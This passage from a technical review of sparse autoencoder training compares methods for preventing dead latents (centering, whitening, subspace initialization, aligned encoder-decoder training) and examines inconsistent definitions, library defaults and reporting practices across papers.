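The smallest centered SAE found more concepts than an uncentered one four times as wide. This is better evidence for centering than a count of dead latents, because a latent could stay alive without representing anything. However, Simon and colleagues chose 187 concepts that SAEs had already detected at least moderately well in ESM2, an older protein model, so the concepts were not a random sample.

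Centering doesn't prevent latents from dying during training. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, a centered ReLU SAE started with no dead latents, but about 80% died under a strong L1 penalty. On AlphaFold3, a centered JumpReLU SAE had no dead latents only because more than 640 were active per input, ten times the target.

The study also doesn't establish how much the offset matters in the very wide SAEs that Anthropic and OpenAI trained. Most of its SAEs on real models had 8,192 latents, and its language models were all small by current standards. Its results therefore don't show whether an offset contributed to the 65% of latents that were dead in Anthropic's largest SAE.

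### When the variance lies in a few directions

Centering failed on Evo1, a model of DNA sequences and one of the models that Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on. It lowered the share of latents that were dead at the start of training only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead at the end. None of them were dead by ReLU, because centering had removed the offset.

Evo1's activations have 4,096 entries, but four directions account for 99% of their variance. A latent's pre-activation therefore depends almost entirely on its encoder's weights along those directions. If one latent has a weight of 0.8 along the main direction and another has 0.1, the first outranks the second on nearly every input where both are positive. As a result, only the latents best aligned with the main directions ever reach the top $k$.

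PCA whitening removes this imbalance. It finds the directions along which the activations vary independently, called principal components, and rescales each one to a variance of 1. Before training, this left no dead latents on any of the models. On Evo1, whitening about 60% of the way was enough. The simpler method of rescaling each original entry to a variance of 1 still left 49% of latents dead because it doesn't remove the correlations between entries.

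Simon and colleagues predict when whitening is needed from the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations really use. If $p_j$ is the share of the variance along principal component $j$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

The effective rank equals the full dimension when the variance is spread evenly, and 1 when all of it lies along one direction. The table shows the share of latents that are dead before training for some of the layers with the lowest effective rank.

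| Model and layer | Effective rank (share of dimension) | No change | Centered | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B, 1 | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0% |
| DINOv2-L, 1 | 1.30% | 55.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ESM3, 1 | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 4 | 1.80% | 61.4% | 0.0% | 0% |

They recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimension. This threshold seems better treated as a warning than a firm rule, because three of the eight layers they list below it had at most 2.3% dead latents after centering alone.

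Whitening can also change what the SAE learns. If the loss is computed on whitened data, a direction that carried a thousandth of the variance counts as much as the one that carried the most. Simon and colleagues suggest that this may even help, citing *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025), which tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For both ReLU and TopK SAEs, the share of variance explained fell by about 5%, while the accuracy of the best single latent at predicting a labeled concept rose by about 7%.

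But Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before they compute the reconstruction error, so their loss still gives each direction its original weight. Their results support whitening the encoder's input but not reweighting the loss. Their five measures also don't include a count of dead latents.

### Starting latents where the data is

A gentler option is to change how the latents are initialized and leave the data unchanged. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, developed this approach for attention outputs, the vectors that a transformer's attention layers add to the residual stream. In the models they studied, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

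These percentages aren't comparable with those of Simon and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues define $p_j$ with standard deviations instead of variances. For two directions with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the effective rank is 1.75 using standard deviations and 1.38 using variances. Either way, attention outputs are a much milder case than Evo1.

Even so, SAEs trained on them lose many latents. Wang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$ on Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. They used no method for reviving latents.

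| Layer | Attention output: effective rank | Dead | Residual stream: effective rank | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 90.3% | 3,664 | 6.7% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 79.9% | 3,611 | 45.7% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 70.5% | 3,634 | 0.3% |

Attention outputs had a higher share of dead latents at every layer, but effective rank can't be the whole explanation. The residual stream has nearly the same effective rank at all three layers, yet its share of dead latents ranges from 0.3% to 45.7%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

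Their method, Active Subspace Initialization, has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Find the directions with the most variance and keep the top 768 of the 4,096.
3. Draw random decoder vectors and remove any part of them that lies outside those directions.
4. Set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder.

Training then proceeds as usual, with no extra computation. The next table compares the method with plain TopK and with AuxK at $k = 50$, again with 32,768 latents. Each cell gives the number of dead latents, followed by the normalized squared error.

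| Attention output | Plain TopK | AuxK | Active Subspace Initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 16,144; 0.334 | 55; 0.322 | 4; 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 7 | 25,836; 0.329 | 98; 0.298 | 5,308; 0.289 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 16,286; 0.3009 | 66; 0.2813 | 566; 0.2809 |

AuxK revived almost every latent here, unlike on AlphaFold3. But in layer 7, the SAE trained with AuxK had only 98 dead latents and still reconstructed its inputs worse than the SAE with 5,308. Wang and colleagues conclude that latents revived by AuxK contribute little to reconstruction. The number of dead latents is therefore a poor way to choose between these two methods.

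With a million latents, plain TopK left 87% dead. Initialization alone left more dead than AuxK did at this width, so Wang and colleagues also replaced Adam with SparseAdam, which updates a weight and its running averages only when the weight gets a gradient. Together, the two changes reduced the dead share to under 1%.

Adam's averages decay while a latent is silent, so momentum doesn't build up, contrary to their explanation of the benefit. But ordinary Adam can still harm such latents in two ways that SparseAdam avoids. Just after a latent stops firing, the leftover momentum keeps moving its weights in the direction that silenced it, by up to about nine more steps' worth at the usual settings. And if the latent fires again after a long silence, its first update is about three times the normal size, as with a latent that resampling has just reset.

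The initialization hardly helped on the residual stream of layer 15, whose activations already use most of the available directions. It also did little for SAEs that start with many active latents and become sparser during training, as in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe. Wang and colleagues found that the latents in these SAEs drift out of the chosen directions before the SAE becomes sparse. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues got a low share of dead latents only by keeping one or two directions, so thousands of latents would all start on a line or in a plane.

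### Tying each encoder vector to its decoder vector

*Aligned Training* reports almost no dead latents, even though it uses no resampling or auxiliary loss and leaves the data unchanged. Its method keeps the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at exactly 1 throughout training. In standard SAEs this product tends to be close to either 1 or 0, and latents with values near 0 tend to be harder to interpret.

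To enforce the constraint, training adjusts a free vector $a_i$ in place of the encoder vector, which the SAE then computes as

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|_2^2}\, d_i$$

The added term moves $a_i$ along the decoder vector until their dot product is 1. For example, latent B from the first section had encoder vector $(0.1, -0.2)$ and decoder vector $(0, 1)$, so their dot product was $-0.2$, and the latent died after one step on $P$. The formula adds $1.2 \times (0, 1)$, which makes the encoder vector $(0.1, 1)$. Latent B now has a pre-activation of 1 on $Q$, the input it is suited to reconstruct. With the decoder held fixed, the same step on $P$ lowers that pre-activation only to 0.95, so the latent survives.

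The experiments used one layer each of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. At the smallest size, about 20% of latents were dead in standard ReLU SAEs and almost none in aligned ones. Alignment also reduced dead latents in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,000 latents. Most runs used only 50 million tokens, but a comparison on Gemma 2 2B with 500 million gave similar results. Aligned SAEs also generally reconstructed their inputs better. The stricter constraint of forcing the encoder to equal the decoder's transpose throughout training also reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

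The constraint doesn't guarantee that latents stay active, though the paper describes it as preventing them from going silent. An input equal to $c$ times the decoder vector gives a pre-activation of $c + b_i$, so a negative enough bias can still silence the latent. A silent latent still gets no gradient, so the low share of dead latents is an experimental result for these two models.

The method also might not help on a model like AlphaFold3. If an SAE starts with encoder and decoder vectors that are equal and have length one, their dot product is already 1. The formula $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$ requires only that the encoder vectors be random and have length one, so it applies to this SAE unchanged. Without centering, an aligned SAE that starts this way would have as many latents dead by ReLU before training as an ordinary one. *Aligned Training* doesn't include any models with a large offset,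 so it doesn't show whether the constraint would help those latents recover.

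## Names, thresholds and code: what to check when reproducing a result

Two papers that report the share of dead latents may define "dead" differently. They may also use the same name for different revival methods, or the same training library with different defaults.

### How long a latent has to be silent

Some papers give the threshold in tokens and others in training steps, which can be converted to tokens only if the batch size is known. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) counts a latent as dead if it doesn't fire for 1,000 steps, or about 8.2 million inputs at its batch size of 8,192. It cites Gao and colleagues for this rule, but they used 10 million tokens. At their much larger batch size, 1,000 steps would have been 131 million tokens. The code of *k sparse autoencoder* also stores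 the threshold in steps, so changing the batch size changes the definition of a dead latent.

Some implementations use much shorter windows. The post *BatchTopK* applies its auxiliary loss to latents that have not fired for five batches of 4,096 tokens. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller count a latent as alive if it fires at least once in 8,192 random tokens, according to the documentation of the dictionary_learning library, *Dictionary learning via sparse autoencoders on neural network activations*. Joseph Bloom's training log, *Jbloom's workspace*, shows a longer window of 5,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, with a density threshold of $10^{-8}$. One firing in that window gives a density of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$, so over the full window a latent falls below the threshold only if it never fires.

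The last column of the table applies each rule to a latent that fires at random on one token in 5 million.

| Source | Rule for a dead latent | Inputs | Chance of counting as dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | silent in a random sample | 8,192 | 99.8% |
| *BatchTopK* | silent for 5 batches | 20,480 | 99.6% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | silent in a sample | 1 million | 82% |
| Jermyn and Templeton | silent for 2 million tokens | 2 million | 67% |
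| Minegishi and colleagues | silent for 1,000 steps | 8.2 million | 19% |
| Gao and colleagues; Templeton and colleagues | silent for 10 million tokens | 10 million | 14% |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues (JumpReLU) | at most one firing | about 10 million | 41% |
| Bloom | silent for 5,000 steps | 20.5 million | 2% |
| Bricken and colleagues | silent for 12,500 steps | 102 million | almost 0% |

If a fifth of an SAE's latents are like this one and the rest fire often, its dead share would be 20% by the first rule, 13% with a window of 2 million tokens, 3% with a window of 10 million, and zero by the last rule. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also count a latent as dead if it fires only once in 10 million tokens, which would raise the 3% to 8%.

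A short sample can make live latents look dead. Marks and colleagues report that between 12% and 45% of the latents in their SAEs for Pythia-70m were alive. One of these SAEs has 32,768 latents and an L0 of 3, so a latent fires on average 0.75 times in the sample of 8,192 tokens. Even if all its latents were equally active, only about 53% would fire at least once. The reported figure of 36% is therefore a poor guide to how many latents are really dead. The SAEs for attention outputs have an L0 of 127 or more, so the small sample explains less of their low figures.

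When the threshold also decides which latents get a revival loss, it affects training as well as the number of latents counted as dead. Under the *BatchTopK* rule, a latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would count as dead about 81% of the time. Bricken and colleagues found that almost all latents with similar densities were interpretable, yet the auxiliary loss would keep training such a latent on the residual.

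If the training data repeats, a long window can be a weaker test for dead latents than its length suggests. By default, Minegishi and colleagues train for 1.6 billion inputs on a dataset of example sentences for words with several meanings. The same sentences probably recur many times within a window of 8.2 million inputs, so a latent for a concept that doesn't appear in them would count as dead however long the window.

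### One name, several methods

Minegishi and colleagues call their revival loss "Ghost Grad" and cite Jermyn and Templeton's note. They say they modified the original method, and their appendix describes something very close to AuxK, with the same threshold, number of dead latents and weight. A reader who sees only the main text would probably implement the exponential and the rescaling from the January 2024 note, neither of which appears in the appendix.

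The auxiliary loss in the appendix is also tricky to implement. It selects the dead latents with the least activation, whereas AuxK selects those with the largest pre-activations. The appendix also doesn't specify an activation function for the selected latents. The paper's default SAE uses a ReLU, so a latent that has been inactive for 10 million tokens had no positive pre-activation on any of them. If the auxiliary loss applies the same ReLU, the latent's output is zero and it gets no gradient. Yet Minegishi and colleagues found that the loss kept the number of dead latents from growing and improved scores on their benchmark. Their code presumably differs from the formula, such as by using the raw pre-activations.

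"Resampling" is just as ambiguous. Papers may use the word for plain re-initialization as well as for Anthropic's procedure, which did much better in Conmy's comparison in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*. Even code that is meant to follow Anthropic can differ from it. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, published a copy of dictionary_learning with their own code. Its standard trainer departs from Anthropic's procedure in four ways:

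- It draws inputs from the current training batch instead of a separate subset of 819,200.
- The probability of drawing an input is proportional to the length of its residual. Anthropic squares a loss that already contains the squared error, so doubling the residual makes an input up to 16 times as likely to be drawn, compared with twice as likely here.
- It never draws an input twice, so it can't reset more latents than there are inputs in the batch.
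- It multiplies the raw input by $0.2\,\nu$ to get the encoder vector, without first scaling the input to length one. If an input has length 10, the encoder vector is ten times too long.

The last difference matters little when the library normalizes the data to a mean squared length of 1, as this copy does by default.

Another trainer in the same copy, one that gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty, has a bug that stops resampling from working. It selects the dead latents' weights with a mask and then assigns new values to part of that selection. In PyTorch, selecting with a mask creates a copy of the weights, so the new values go into that copy and the SAE's own weights don't change. The trainer still resets Adam's averages and prints how many neurons it is resampling. Someone checking only the settings and the log would probably think resampling had taken place.

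### What the training libraries do by default

The dictionary_learning library had resampling from its first release in 2023. *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* describes resetting dead latents every 30,000 steps, including at step 90,000 of a 100,000-step run. Some of the resulting SAEs had a spike of latents that fired very often. Samuel Marks speculates there, with very low confidence, that the last reset came too late, because newly reset latents tend to fire often and may need more than 10,000 steps to settle. If so, a count of live latents at the end of such a run would include many that are alive only because they were recently reset.

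An outside contributor added ghost gradients to the library, apparently in early 2024. Both methods had become marginal by version 0.1.0, released on 12 February 2025 according to PyPI (2025), the public index of Python packages. Resampling runs only if the user sets an interval, and the documentation lists ghost gradients among experimental features that are likely to be deprecated. In the copy of the library that Pach and colleagues published, neither the standard trainer nor the TopK trainer has a setting for ghost gradients, and a comment describes the repeated learning-rate warmup used with resampling as "rarely used in practice".

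That copy also has a trainer that is named after Anthropic's April 2024 recipe but has different default settings. The trainer supports neither revival method. Its default learning rate is 0.001, 20 times Anthropic's, and doesn't fall at the end of training unless the user turns on decay. Its default sparsity coefficient is 0.1 instead of 5, but the two are on different scales. Anthropic scales inputs to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, and this library scales them to about 1, so Anthropic's $\lambda = 5$ corresponds to $5/\sqrt{n}$ here. For inputs with $n = 768$ entries, that is 0.18, so the library's default penalty is a little over half as strong as Anthropic's.

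The TopK trainer uses AuxK by default, with OpenAI's threshold and weight, and initializes $b_d$ to the geometric median of the first batch. According to dictionary_learning's *Releases* (2025), version 0.1.0 included several fixes to the auxiliary loss, one of which stops that loss's gradient from reaching the live latents through the reconstruction. It also corrected the standard SAE's reconstruction loss. PyPI lists no earlier version, so a paper that used older code has to give the exact commit for others to know which fixes that code included.

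SAELens grew out of Bloom's training code, whose early log had settings for both resampling and ghost gradients. Version 6, available by October 2025, removed ghost gradients along with other options that its developers considered outdated or rarely used. According to the SAELens migration guide, the library now always uses the decoder initialization from Anthropic's April 2024 recipe and weights the L1 penalty by the decoder norms. An unofficial *SAELens API Reference* still has an example that turns on ghost gradients, a setting that version 6 no longer accepts.

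Two other changes in version 6 affect dead latents. $b_d$ now always starts at zero, and the guide lists the options for initializing it as removed, so users whose activations have a large offset would have to center them themselves. The default JumpReLU bandwidth also rose from 0.001 to 0.05. A latent's threshold gets a gradient only when the pre-activation is within a window of this width around the threshold, so a silent latent's pre-activation can now be 50 times further below the threshold and still give it a gradient.

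The version 6 edition of SAELens' *Training SAEs* guide gives ReLU with an L1 penalty as the default, while a newer edition recommends BatchTopK as state of the art and easy to train. Minor versions can matter too, since SAELens' *Releases* (2025) records that version 6.14.0 began rescaling the decoder of TopK SAEs during training.

The research group EleutherAI took a simpler approach in its sparsify library, which roughly follows Gao and colleagues. Its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, rules out support for L1 training and mentions neither resampling nor ghost gradients. A copy of the library kept by the nonprofit FAR AI lists AuxK as implemented. But the current documentation doesn't give the AuxK loss weight or the threshold for dead latents, so knowing that a run used sparsify isn't enough to tell whether or how it revived dead latents.

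### Released SAEs trained with ghost gradients

The clearest case is Bloom's set of 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small, released in February 2024. Bloom documented training them with ghost gradients, but the misplaced ReLU makes them poor examples of the method Jermyn and Templeton described.

Marks and colleagues released a new set of SAEs for Pythia-70m at about the time their library began supporting ghost gradients. They don't document whether they used the method for these SAEs, though each one comes with a file of its training settings. Similarly, Bloom's log contains four runs from a project named after a ghost-gradient experiment, but the column for ghost gradients is blank in all four.

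### The effect of informal publication

Anthropic introduced ghost gradients and later withdrew them in its informal monthly notes. The January 2024 page now has a notice under the method's heading: "Our views on ghost grads have changed." The notice links to the March update but gives no reason, and the original text below it still describes the method as significantly better than resampling. The February issue of the Transformer Circuits Thread has a similar notice about Adam's beta1 setting and pruning.

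These notices help only people who return to the page. Minegishi and colleagues cite the January note, whose title calls ghost gradients an improvement on resampling, but not the March update that withdrew the recommendation. The January note also came without code, so others had to work out the details from a list of steps. This may explain the mistakes in Bloom's implementation and in the implementations that *A note on ghost grads* describes.

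Researchers can still adopt a method that was published informally. Ghost gradients had no code or benchmarks, yet Bloom released SAEs trained with them by 2 February 2024. The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* suggests that researchers ignored Anthropic's January 2025 recipe because it came without code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification. It also suggests that by 2025 researchers already had Google DeepMind's JumpReLU code and found BatchTopK easier to train, which seems a stronger explanation. In early 2024, by contrast, the main alternative to ghost gradients was resampling, which was awkward to implement.

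The format also has an advantage. Anthropic could correct itself within weeks, much faster than a conference paper would have allowed.

### What a paper should report

For others to reproduce a dead share, a paper should give:

- the number of inputs in the test, the number of firings it allows, and whether the inputs come from training or a separate sample
- the batch size, the total number of training inputs, how often the data repeats, and when the last reset took place
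- the language model, the layer and the part of the layer, with any centering, scaling or whitening of the activations
- the number of latents, the activation function, the final L0, and how the sparsity penalty or $k$ changes during training
- the starting values of the encoder, decoder and biases
- the optimizer's settings and the learning-rate schedule
- the formula for any revival loss, including the activation function for dead latents, the scale factors, and what the backward pass holds constant
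- the library's version or commit, with every setting that differs from the default

Publishing how often each latent fired on a stated number of tokens would help even more, because other researchers could then apply a different cutoff without running the SAE again. SAELens can already load firing rates with a released SAE, although since version 6 users have to request them separately.
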